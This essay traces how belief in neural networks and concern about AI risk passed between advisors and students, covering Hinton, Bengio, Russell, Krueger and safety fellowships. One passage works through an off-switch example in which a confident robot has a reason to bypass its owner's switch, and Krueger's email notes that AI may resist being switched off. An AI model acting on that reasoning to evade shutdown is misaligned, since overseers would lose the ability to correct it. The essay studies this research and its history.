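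Their network, AlexNet, won in 2012. It got about 15 or 16 per cent of the pictures wrong, while the best older systems had levelled off at about 25 per cent. This result did more than any other to persuade the field that neural networks worked.

LeCun had seen the same opportunity and tried to get the students and postdocs in his laboratory to take it, but they all declined, even though they had chosen to work with one of the most committed believers in neural networks. In Toronto, the idea came from a student, Sutskever, and his advisor, Hinton, was reluctant. If belief in scale belongs to this lineage, some of it probably passed from student to advisor.

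A tree of doctorates would miss much of who trained whom in deep learning. For example, Alex Krizhevsky, after whom AlexNet is named, is not among the 38 people listed as Hinton's doctoral students.

### How the winners tell it

Most accounts of this history come from people who turned out to be right. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) gives a reason to be careful with these accounts. It starts from the view that researchers can always interpret a result in more than one way, so evidence alone never ends a scientific controversy. One side wins when it has so many arguments, allies and resources that the other can no longer compete. The losers either give in or carry on in isolation, hoping to reopen the question. People then forget the arguments, and the winning view starts to look obvious.

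Olazaran argued that AI researchers settled the controversy over neural networks in favor of symbolic AI in the late 1960s, then reopened it in the late 1980s. In a later article in Social Studies of Science, he examined the official story that Minsky and Papert had shown further progress to be impossible. He attributed this story to the growing authority of symbolic AI researchers, who controlled much of the funding, and noted that people rewrote it after neural networks revived. Hinton similarly points out that Minsky and Papert's proofs applied to networks with one layer of adjustable connections and left open what deeper networks could do.

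The story that belief in neural networks passed faithfully from advisor to student may be another official history. *Six degrees of separation*, a University of Toronto profile of Hinton's former students, says Brendan Frey's doctorate opened his eyes to the possibilities of deep learning. Frey graduated in 1997, when hardly anyone used that phrase, and his thesis title refers to graphical models, a different family of statistical methods. He later founded a company that applies deep learning to genetics. The profile may fairly describe what he learned, but it makes his path look much more direct than it would have in 2000.

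Olazaran finished his thesis in 1991, when neural networks were back in fashion. A historian who interviewed the same people in 2003 might well have described Hinton as a stubborn professor whose students had wisely moved on to other things, even though his teaching would have been the same.

AlexNet is difficult to reconcile with Olazaran's claim that technical superiority results from winning a controversy and never causes the win. People outside Hinton's group had set the rules of the contest, and AlexNet's margin of victory was too large to dispute. Hinton recalls that two of his most vigorous opponents in computer vision, Jitendra Malik and Andrew Zisserman, looked at the results and accepted that he had been right. Zisserman's group switched to neural networks and within about a year was building better ones than Hinton's. By then neural networks could spread without passing from advisor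 to student. Zisserman had not trained with Hinton, so he can't have inherited the belief from him, and most of the thousands of researchers who came later didn't inherit it either.

### Computers, data and luck

Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, agree that supporters of symbolic AI long mocked and excluded people who worked on neural networks, but they put more weight on material conditions, arguing that the revival depended on massive datasets and far greater computing power. They also mapped which authors were cited together in 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence, and found that the 100 most cited authors fell into two tight clusters. This suggests that whole research communities, much larger than any one advisor's group, shared a loyalty to an approach, although a citation map can't show who convinced whom.

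If neural networks succeeded largely because computers became faster, the success of Hinton's students is weaker evidence of inherited taste than it seems. Suppose ten advisors are equally stubborn and equally good at passing on their convictions, but each backs a different method. Computers then become a million times faster, which happens to help one method far more than the others. People would later credit that advisor's students with superb inherited taste and barely remember the other nine groups, even though all ten groups had inherited their advisors' beliefs to the same degree.

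At Edinburgh, Power took up symbolic AI, and Hinton describes him as just the kind of student Longuet-Higgins wanted. If an advisor's conviction passed to any student in that laboratory, it probably passed from Longuet-Higgins to Power, though theirs is not the case people now write about.

Hinton was lucky, but he also had reasons for his bet. He thought the brain proved that a system of simple connected units could be intelligent. But he couldn't have known how fast computers would improve. Hinton says that when the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report on British AI research in the early 1970s, both Lighthill and his opponents assumed computers would never become a million times faster, which Hinton considers reasonable for the time. Hinton himself kept asking Longuet-Higgins for six more months, and says it was lucky he didn't tell him it would take 50 years.

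The rewards after 2012 made the lineage more prominent. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a company solely so that a larger one could hire them, and Microsoft, Google, DeepMind and Baidu bid for it in an auction run from Lake Tahoe. The three stopped the bidding at 44 million dollars because they wanted to work at Google. Companies everywhere were looking for people who could train large networks. Few professors had taught the subject, so a good share of the candidates had trained with Hinton, LeCun or Bengio.

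## Where did concern about AI risk begin, and which lineages carried it?

Few of the people who first warned that machines might escape human control worked on neural networks, and hardly any had trained one another. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 radio talk that a machine that could think might think "more intelligently than we do, and then where should we be?" The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell quoted the passage in *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017). In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people, as Tech Policy Press recounts in *Contesting AI Safety*.

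The statistician I. J. Good made the best-known argument in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good had worked under Turing as a wartime codebreaker, so the idea may have passed between them, though as colleagues rather than as advisor and student.

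Two later writers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, turned the worry into a cause. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 and later started LessWrong, a forum about reasoning where people also argued about AI. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. In his example of a badly described goal, a machine told to make paperclips turns the whole planet into them. Yudkowsky never went to university and Bostrom trained in philosophy, so neither could have inherited the concern from a line of AI researchers.

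### Russell's warnings

Russell was the first leading AI researcher to campaign about AI risk. The first edition of the field's standard textbook, which he wrote with Peter Norvig in the mid-1990s, had a section called "What if we do succeed?" In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he said he wrote the section because people in AI didn't seem to be thinking about the question, and he credited no teacher with the idea.

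In August 2013 Russell chaired a panel on the future of AI at the main international AI conference, in Beijing. He wrote in his slides, *The Future of AI*, that success would be the biggest event in human history, "and perhaps the last event in human history". Joanna Bryson, one of the panellists, described the session in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (2013). The hall was full, even though it was a Friday afternoon and people could have gone sightseeing. The panel argued over whether humanity ever really faces threats to its existence. Russell wanted AI researchers to organise themselves as biologists had over biological weapons, and to do better than the physicists had. Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car, was extremely optimistic.

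In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. By the end of March, about 300 research groups had applied for a share of the money Elon Musk had given for such work.

Almost anyone could agree with the letter's central demand, that AI systems "must do what we want them to do", so the signatures don't show that these people feared a catastrophe. In *Diary of a Doomer*, David Krueger reprints an email he wrote at the time, as a master's student in deep learning at Montreal. He complained that the research priorities published with the letter lacked urgency, and suspected that this was deliberate, to win wider support. That May, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk acknowledged that some mainstream AI researchers still dismissed the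 concerns, in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* (2015), its announcement of a lecture by Russell in Cambridge.

### Why his standing did not persuade deep learning researchers

Krueger recalls that people around him dismissed Russell as a "GOFAI" ("good old-fashioned AI") researcher, meaning one who took the symbolic approach. The label was unfair, because much of Russell's research was on probability, learning and decision-making with limited computing power. But he was a leading figure in the field that had ignored neural networks for years, and his textbook was the one students had read before deep learning became dominant.

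His reputation may even have counted for less with these researchers than with others. AlexNet had just proved them right against the rest of the field, so they had little reason to defer to other researchers about the dangers of their success.

The argument also suited a different kind of machine from the best-known neural networks of 2013, which labelled photographs. Russell spoke of systems that optimise a "utility function", a formula that scores how good each outcome is. He saw a connection between the two sooner than most, and in 2015 he was struck by a network that had taught itself to play Atari games from the screen and the score. But a machine that outwitted humanity probably seemed very remote to someone who spent the day trying to get a network to recognise cats.

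Personal contact was also missing. Physicists learned Feynman diagrams from people they worked with, but few deep learning researchers had worked with Russell. They mostly came across his argument in newspapers, alongside remarks by Musk and Stephen Hawking. Krueger remembers that nearly all of them were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation.

Krueger took a side in these arguments and is describing the researchers he knew, so his account may not fit the whole field. Russell eventually influenced some of the sceptics. Yoshua Bengio, who was one of them in 2015, later described one of Russell's books as a turning point in his thinking.

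### Russell's students at Berkeley

The clearest case of an advisor passing on the concern is Dylan Hadfield-Menell. According to CHAI's *Spotlights*, he came to Berkeley from MIT, where he had taken a master's degree with two other professors, and his doctoral advisors were Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded.)

Hadfield-Menell started out in robotics. Towards the end of his first year, he says in the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, "my advisor came back from a sabbatical" and began to talk about existential risk and how to give AI the right goals. About a year later, Hadfield-Menell made this his main subject. He doesn't name the advisor, but it was almost certainly Russell, since Dragan had not yet joined Berkeley and Russell had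 chaired the panel in Beijing shortly before Hadfield-Menell's first year began.

Selection is an unlikely explanation, because Hadfield-Menell chose his advisor before the advisor started talking this way in the lab. Hinton's advisor also changed his mind, but Hinton refused to follow him. One difference is that Hinton already had a firm view on the question, while Hadfield-Menell, as far as he describes it, had none.

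Russell also had research that a student worried about AI could work on. One example was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. A household robot that sees someone grind coffee every morning should infer that the person values coffee. Hadfield-Menell and his advisors extended this to machines that account for their uncertainty about people's goals, and used it to study when a machine would let someone switch it off.

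As an invented example, suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. If the robot goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner stops it only when the action is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so this is the robot's best option.

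This result depends on the robot's doubt and the owner's good judgement. Suppose the robot is 99 per cent sure that the action is good and thinks the owner makes the wrong choice one time in ten. Going ahead is worth about 9.7 and letting the owner decide is worth about 8.9, so the robot has a reason to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell likewise concluded from the mathematics that a system loses its incentive to obey people if it grows confident about what they want and thinks they make mistakes.

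A student could publish this kind of work at ordinary AI conferences, so taking up the concern required much less sacrifice than it did for Janet Mertz, who had to give up an experiment. Hadfield-Menell may therefore have been drawn partly by a good mathematical problem.

The concern then spread between students. Daniel Filan (2021), another Berkeley doctoral student, says that long conversations with Hadfield-Menell in his first couple of years helped shape how he saw research on existential risk. Hadfield-Menell now has students of his own at MIT, where he runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group.

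Rohin Shah had the same three advisors, but he was already worried about AI risk when he came to them. He began his doctorate on program synthesis, in which software writes other software. According to the Machine Ethics podcast, he became convinced that building safe AI was really important and moved to Russell's centre at the start of his fourth year. Shah also ran student groups for effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to do as much good as they can with their careers and donations. He had been involved in the movement for several years when he appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018).

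In that interview, Shah also said he had become less optimistic about inverse reinforcement learning, Russell's favourite method, partly because of his own research. Researchers can't distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make by looking at behaviour alone. If Shah picks an apple over an orange, he may prefer apples, or he may prefer oranges and be very bad at getting what he wants. Researchers can rule out the second explanation only by assuming something about how people choose.

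So Hadfield-Menell seems to have acquired both the concern and the method from his advisor, while Shah arrived with the concern and came to doubt the method. The dates help explain the difference. CHAI opened in August 2016 with a $5.6 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. At its launch, Russell told the Future of Life Institute that he hoped to find and train doctoral students and postdocs to carry the work forward. From then on, students already worried about AI had an obvious place to apply. Russell's later students are therefore weaker evidence of his influence than Hadfield-Menell is, even though more of them share his views.

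### Marcus Hutter's students

The theorist Marcus Hutter studies what perfect intelligence would be, without asking how to build it. One of his doctoral students, Shane Legg, co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. Another, Jan Leike, has led safety research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic.

In 2007 Legg and Hutter proposed a formula for the intelligence of any agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

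The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simpler environments count for more. One that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of about 1 in 1,000, and one that needs 20 bits has about 1 in a million.

Under this definition, an agent is intelligent if it collects a lot of reward in many different settings, regardless of what the reward is for. A machine could therefore be very intelligent without being wise enough to want good things, which removes a common source of comfort. The theory also makes it natural to ask whether such an agent would seize control of whatever delivers its reward. A student who worked with this mathematics every day was well placed to see the problem, whatever the advisor thought about it.

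Hutter wrote about an intelligence explosion in 2012, but he treated it mainly as a scientific puzzle. Legg was more worried. He has said that around 2001, before he began his doctorate, a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil convinced him that human-level AI could arrive within a few decades. He ended his 2008 thesis by discussing how a superintelligent machine might lead to disaster, and in 2011 he told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century. LessWrong published the interview in a series that Krueger later sent to his colleagues in Montreal.

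Legg therefore expected powerful AI before he met Hutter, although it is less clear when he began to fear it. It is even less clear whether Leike moved to Australia for his doctorate because he was worried about AI. His early research was on proving that computer programs eventually stop, and he wrote a paper with MIRI researchers during his doctorate. A third student, Tom Everitt, wrote his thesis on making general AI safe and surveyed the safety literature with Hutter in 2018. By then the students may have been drawing their advisor towards the subject.

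The lineages also mixed. Filan wrote a paper with Hutter and Leike in Australia before he went to Berkeley. Legg did his doctorate at the Swiss institute where Schmidhuber had his group, so concern about AI risk and deep learning research were present at the same institute long before most deep learning researchers took that concern seriously.

### Jacob Steinhardt's group

Jacob Steinhardt belongs to a later generation and works on deep learning itself. As a doctoral student at Stanford, he posted on LessWrong and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with five others. The paper recast concern about AI risk as practical problems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from breaking things that nobody told it to protect. He then became a professor at Berkeley.

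His best-known student is Dan Hendrycks, whose other advisor was the security researcher Dawn Song. Hendrycks has said that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, steered him towards AI safety before he reached Berkeley. He later co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

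This looks mostly like selection. Hendrycks was already concerned about AI risk when he arrived, and he found an advisor, Steinhardt, who shared that concern. Steinhardt could still have helped him turn it into research that other computer scientists respected, which matters a good deal for a young researcher with an unpopular worry.

Academic ancestry doesn't explain either man's concern. Steinhardt's advisor, Percy Liang, was a student of Michael Jordan. Jordan also advised Andrew Ng, who advised Abbeel, who advised Hadfield-Menell. This lineage includes some of the most worried researchers in AI, but also one of the least worried, Ng, who compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

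### Books, forums and fellowships

Krueger got his concern about AI risk and his training from different places. At college in 2007, a fellow student who admired Kurzweil persuaded him that creating AI would be the most important event in human history. He later found arguments about extinction in what he calls obscure corners of the internet. Late in 2012 he watched Hinton's free online course on neural networks, saw that they worked, and decided that advanced AI was decades away rather than a century. He applied to Montreal partly because he was afraid, and found that most people there had not thought about the risk. His arguments with Bengio, one of his supervisors, came later.

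In this case the concern cannot have come from the advisor. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, think such routes are typical. They describe people worried about AI risk as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They say it sustains itself through web forums, careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions. Their opening example, which mentions no advisor, is an imaginary undergraduate who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models.

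Fellowships such as MATS have since made this route more formal, and the largest have published figures on what their participants do afterwards. The table combines figures from MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* and from Anthropic.

| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks, often with a 6–12 month extension | 4 months |
| Participants | 631 since late 2021 | More than 200 since early 2025 |
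| What they do next | 75% of alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security | Over 35% of past cohorts joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety |

Anthropic does not require a doctorate, earlier papers or experience in machine learning, so someone can now enter the field without having had an advisor.

Selection, rather than influence, could explain most of the MATS figure. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers, so the organisers could choose people who already meant to work on safety. According to a MATS analysis of a 2025 survey, alumni credited the programme with better research skills, a stronger CV, professional connections and references from mentors, none of which is a change of mind about the danger of AI. The survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that enthusiastic and successful alumni were more likely to answer.

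Not all alumni stay in AI safety. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three early alumni reported working on AI capabilities, or making systems more powerful. Two of them were on the Anthropic team that does the first and largest stage of training.

The fellowships create something like new lineages. Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, mentored Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research organisation Timaeus; Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research; and Nina Panickssery, who joined Anthropic and has since mentored others. Johannes Treutlein worked with Hubinger before starting a doctorate at Russell's centre. Of these ties, academic family trees record only Treutlein's doctorate, so anyone relying on them would trace his concern to Berkeley.

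A community that trains its own members has drawbacks. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who built institutions outside universities escaped some of academia's bad habits but may have lost some of its strengths. A doctoral student whose advisor is worried about AI risk still has to satisfy examiners who may not share that worry, while a fellow who learns from one safety researcher and then works for another may meet fewer people with a reason to object to it.

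### Did money create the concern?

In *Doom, Inc* (2023), Brownell reported that that year's warnings came from a "coordinated and well-funded global effort". Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, Russell's centre, and the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told her that academics always crave funding and that the money had probably influenced some junior researchers. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found none of their arguments plausible. He saw only people using "all the levers to generate fear". Ramón Brena, a retired researcher who had signed the call for a pause, declined to sign the statement on extinction because something about it felt off.

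Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute replied that the institute had taken no money from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and was not affiliated with effective altruism. Bengio said that he did not belong to either organisation or consider himself an effective altruist. Some critics instead accuse the heads of AI companies of inventing the danger to make their products sound impressive. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, a writer who had been close to the subject since at least 2009 points out that none of the prominent AI companies existed then, which answers this accusation but not the earlier one against the funders.

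The dates also rule out the strongest version of the charge against the funders. Turing, Wiener and Good wrote decades before anyone paid for such work, and Russell raised the question in his textbook about 20 years before his centre received its grant. Hadfield-Menell had also changed his research subject before the centre existed.

Cho's claim is narrower and much more plausible. Money can change how many people work on a problem without changing anyone's beliefs. It lets people who are already worried stay in research and helps their advisors take on more students. It can also attract people who would have been happy to work on something else, and some of them may come to share the concern once they work with colleagues who hold it. In a tree of advisors and students, all of these effects would look like students inheriting the concern from their advisors.

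The collapse of the FTX Future Fund might help show whether funding caused people's concern about AI. In 2022 the fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave large sums to people and organisations concerned about AI. Late that year his exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved, for reasons unrelated to AI. Ahmed and colleagues write that the community was still strong afterwards, but other funders remained, and ChatGPT's release in the same month gave people a new reason to worry. Researchers could follow people who lost their grants and compare them with similar people who had other funding. If most of those who lost their grants kept working on AI risk, in their spare time if necessary, the money probably wasn't the source of their concern.

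## Did students change Hinton's and Bengio's minds about AI risk?

David Krueger was already worried about AI when he went to study in Montreal. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had hoped the experts would have good reasons not to be. Ten years after he began studying in Montreal, Yoshua Bengio, who had supervised his master's degree, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose online lectures had drawn him into the field, were both warning the world about AI. Krueger may have helped persuade them, but the timing alone doesn't show that he did.

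This is a good case for studying upward influence because selection can't explain much of it. Krueger chose Montreal because it was one of the best places in the world for deep learning, not because of Bengio's views on risk. He kept quiet about his own fears when he arrived, so Bengio can't have picked him for them.

### The argument in Montreal

Most of what follows is Krueger's recollection. Soon after he joined the laboratory in 2013, a colleague asked over drinks what would happen once AI became superhuman. Krueger said it would "eat the earth", meaning it would turn the planet and everyone on it into something more useful to it. The others looked at him as if he were crazy and seemed surprised that he had thought about the question at all.

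The subject became harder to avoid after Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Krueger remembers Bengio saying that the news was full of fears because "people read too much science fiction". Bengio went on Radio Canada to play down those fears, then posted the broadcast to the laboratory's mailing list, along with an article criticising the open letter that Stuart Russell had drafted.

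Krueger replied with the email that complained about the letter's lack of urgency. He also raised a problem described in the research priorities published with the letter: an AI system may have a reason to avoid being switched off. He quoted researchers' admission that nobody had solved it. He thought politics mattered even more than research, because companies and countries would profit from powerful AI well before it harmed them.

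The thread grew to 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. The two men also argued in person around that time. Krueger most vividly remembers Bengio's point that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent.

People tend to remember their opponents' worst arguments, so the whale argument may not represent Bengio's case fairly. Krueger reproduces his own first email in full but only paraphrases Bengio. The emails would be much better evidence than anyone's memory, because they would show whether Bengio conceded anything between his first reply and his eleventh.

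Krueger says Bengio softened fairly quickly, going from treating the concern as nonsense to calling it valid and worth a few people's time, though less pressing than other problems. Krueger places this in about 2016, and sums up Bengio's attitude to Krueger's work then as "You're probably kind of wasting your time".

Krueger's arguments may have caused this shift, but the field was changing too, and Bengio could have changed with it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out that year, and a leading machine learning conference held its first workshop on the topic. Krueger noticed that strangers at conferences had also stopped mocking him and now listened politely before changing the subject.

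### Bengio's own account

In autumn 2023 Bengio told the journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, that Krueger had been very concerned about these questions in those years but that he himself "didn't really pay too much attention". Bengio thought the danger was so far away that nobody could do much about it, and that the benefits would arrive first. Krueger went on to do a doctorate with Aaron Courville, one of Bengio's colleagues.

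In 2019 Bengio read Russell's book *Human Compatible* before it was published. He writes in his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he understood the argument intellectually but had not absorbed what it meant for his own career. He still thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He assumed it would probably work quite differently from current systems, so safeguards would be hard to design in advance. He was glad that some people studied safety, and he kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately.

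When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it handled language, and GPT-4, released in March, was visibly better at reasoning. As far as he could tell, its developers had mostly just used more computing power and more or better data. He had argued in his own papers that reasoning would require ingredients these systems lacked, and he had spent over two years on a method that might supply them. Since the systems had got this far without those ingredients, and he was already working on them, he thought human-level AI might be close. He cut his forecast to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

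That spring he signed a letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He also read more AI safety research and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He told Lovely that Russell's book had already begun to show him that this problem was hard, but it was after his forecast changed that the conclusion followed like "one plus one equals two".

Bengio thanks Krueger and 14 other people at the end of his essay but doesn't say what any of them did. Academics usually thank people for commenting on a draft, so this is only weak evidence that Krueger had changed Bengio's mind.

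Bengio was more specific in April 2026, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Asked why he had ignored the danger for so long, he mentioned Russell's book and then Krueger, who "exposed me to these thoughts". But he said he had been working to make AI smarter, and "you want to feel good about your work". He thinks reason alone seldom overcomes that feeling, and that love of his children overcame it in his case. He said that after ChatGPT he couldn't have lived with himself if he had done nothing.

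This emotional explanation still depends on the forecast. Bengio presumably loved his children just as much in 2015, when he dismissed the danger on the radio. By 2023 he thought the danger could arrive within their lifetimes, and he also had a grandson, who was about 20 months old when Bengio wrote the essay.

| Period | Bengio's view | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | The fears come from science fiction | Krueger |
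| About 2016 | A valid concern, but not a pressing one | Krueger |
| 2019 | Russell's argument makes sense, but matters only in the distant future | Bengio |
| Spring 2023 | Human-level AI may be 5 to 20 years away, and nobody knows how to control it | Bengio |

The two men's accounts are consistent with each other, although each has had plenty of time to tidy his story, and some of Bengio's other statements fit less well. In University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024), he recalls that "only a few nuts like me" were urging caution in the early days, when hardly anyone thought computers could be a risk. Yet he wrote in his 2023 essay that for most of his career he had not thought about how people might misuse his research. He did take up some dangers well before 2023, including discrimination, autonomous weapons and the use of AI to influence people through advertising.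 He may have had these in mind, rather than the loss of control that Krueger feared. Even so, the remark is a reason not to rely too heavily on his memory of what he believed decades ago.

### Hinton's change of mind

Hinton describes a much more abrupt change. Fortune (May 2023) quoted him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people.

Before that, he had worried about how people would use AI. He hated the idea of autonomous weapons, and had left a job in the United States because of government funding for AI. He says he had "kind of ignored the existential threat" in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*. Krueger remembers him, Bengio and LeCun playing down the danger when journalists asked about it in the mid-2010s. Like Bengio, Hinton thought there was plenty of time. He had expected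 AI smarter than people to take 30 to 50 years or longer, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*.

Hinton told Ben Lazarus of The Spectator that he changed his mind partly because of PaLM, a large language model at Google, where he then worked. He was shocked that it could explain why a joke was funny, and concluded that such models might be a better form of intelligence than ours. He said he had believed the opposite for 49 of the 50 years he had worked on the subject.

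Hinton bases his argument for this on how machines share what they learn. Thousands of computers can run identical copies of one neural network, each learning from different data, and the copies can then combine their changes by exchanging connection strengths. People can't do this because no two brains are wired alike, so they have to put what they know into words. Bengio, who cites a talk Hinton gave on the subject in Cambridge in May 2023, puts the speed of human speech at 39 bits a second. Reading a trillion connection strengths aloud at that speed, with each stored in 16 bits, would take about 13,000 years, while a link that carries 100 gigabits a second could copy them to another computer in under three minutes.

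Hinton seems to have changed his mind about AI risk through his own research. In an interview excerpted in a page of notes on him, he says he did so "because of the research I was doing at Google". He had been trying to design language models for analog hardware, which would use much less power, and came to appreciate what a system gives up when it isn't digital. The notes are an informal source, but the explanation agrees with what he told journalists in 2023.

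Hinton's reasons for leaving Google help explain when he spoke out, but not why he had become worried. Sara Brown of MIT's business school reported that he left partly because of his age, which was 75. He also told Lazarus that he wanted to be able to praise Google's record credibly, and that anyone who works for an organisation censors themselves to some extent. His private views may therefore have changed some time before his public ones.

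In all these explanations, the cause is something a machine did or something Hinton worked out about machines. He does credit other people with helping him in his scientific work, but that is different from changing his mind about its dangers. When he won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, he called his collaborators Terry Sejnowski and David Rumelhart his mentors and acknowledged his students' part in his life's work, according to Fortune (2024).

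### Sutskever and OpenAI

If a student did influence Hinton, it was most likely Ilya Sutskever. He had already talked a reluctant Hinton into the AlexNet project. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, which began as a non-profit aiming to make advanced AI benefit humanity, so for years he worked alongside people who took the danger seriously.

Sutskever made safety his main job in July 2023, when OpenAI put him and Jan Leike in charge of a new team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. That November he joined other board members in dismissing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was back within days, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that plans to build a safe superintelligent system before it sells anything else.

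At the press briefing after he won the Nobel Prize, Hinton said he was "particularly proud" that one of his students had fired Altman. His approval does not show that Sutskever had influenced him. Hinton had gone public with his worries about AI in May 2023, two months before OpenAI announced the new team and six months before Altman's dismissal, so neither event can have changed his mind. It is also uncertain whether Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman because of safety, since the board's public complaint was that Altman had not been consistently candid with it.

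Hinton and Sutskever could still have influenced each other in private before 2023. They could also have reached the same view separately, because both worked at companies that gave them early access to the strongest models. As OpenAI's chief scientist, Sutskever could use GPT-4 months before Bengio and the public saw it.

### Who started the extinction statement?

Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories to the one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Sutskever as a signatory.

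Krueger told the Canadian committee that he initiated the statement, and he repeated this to Mattila in 2026, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* When the statement came out, Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that the centre had organised it and that Krueger, by then a professor at Cambridge, had "helped push for" it. Both accounts could be true if Krueger proposed the statement and the centre gathered the signatures, although O'Brien gives Krueger a smaller role than Krueger gives himself.

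A former student had started a statement about the danger he and his advisor had argued over in 2015, and the advisor signed it. But the statement can't have changed Bengio's mind or Hinton's, because Bengio had signed the call for a pause two months earlier and Hinton had been giving interviews about the danger all month.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to make it easier for worried researchers to speak. It explains that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it aims to make the growing number of worried experts widely known. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, told O'Brien that many people had been "silently speaking among each other". Krueger testified that researchers had feared that raising the subject would harm their careers.

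If they are right, some of the apparent change of opinion in 2023 was a change in what people were willing to say. An advisor might have adopted a student's view in 2018 but not said so until 2023. This probably doesn't apply to Bengio, who writes that before 2023 he felt good about his work and looked the other way.

### Persuasion, preparation or evidence

Students may have persuaded Hinton and Bengio outright, or taught them an argument that mattered only once the technology had improved. Or they may have made no difference, because the new models would have alarmed both men anyway.

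Bengio didn't change his research until about seven years after his arguments with Krueger. If Krueger had persuaded him, we would expect the change to have come during the arguments or soon afterwards. Hinton, who had no student like Krueger, changed at about the same time as Bengio, when we would expect him to have changed later or not at all. Persuasion can explain at most the milder shift by 2016, and the evidence for that is Krueger's memory.

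Bengio told Wiblin that newspaper articles and television interviews rarely change people's minds about AI, and that persuading them takes hours of almost one-to-one conversation in which they can test their objections. A doctoral or master's student is well placed to offer this. Krueger did, yet Bengio carried on as before. Arguing may even have made Bengio slower to change his mind, since he also thinks people find it hard to retreat from a view once they have committed to it. By the end of the email thread, he had defended his view on the radio and in 11 replies to his own laboratory.

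If the new models alone were responsible, leading researchers should have become worried at about the same time, whoever their students were, and should explain the change by pointing to what the models could do. The timing fits this well, and so do Hinton's and Bengio's explanations. But LeCun saw the same models and wasn't alarmed. To fear a capable machine, a person also has to believe that people might fail to control it, and the models' new abilities, such as explaining jokes, were evidence only that AI was becoming more capable.

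Preparation would explain how old arguments could have no effect for years and then a large one. Suppose a researcher estimates the chance of losing control of AI within 20 years by multiplying the chance that human-level AI arrives in that time by the chance that people fail to control it if it does. The figures below are invented, except for 90 per cent, which is roughly Bengio's confidence in his new forecast.

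| | Thinks control is easy (10% chance of failure) | Thinks control is hard (50% chance of failure) |
|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT (5% chance of arrival) | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| After ChatGPT (90% chance of arrival) | 9% | 45% |

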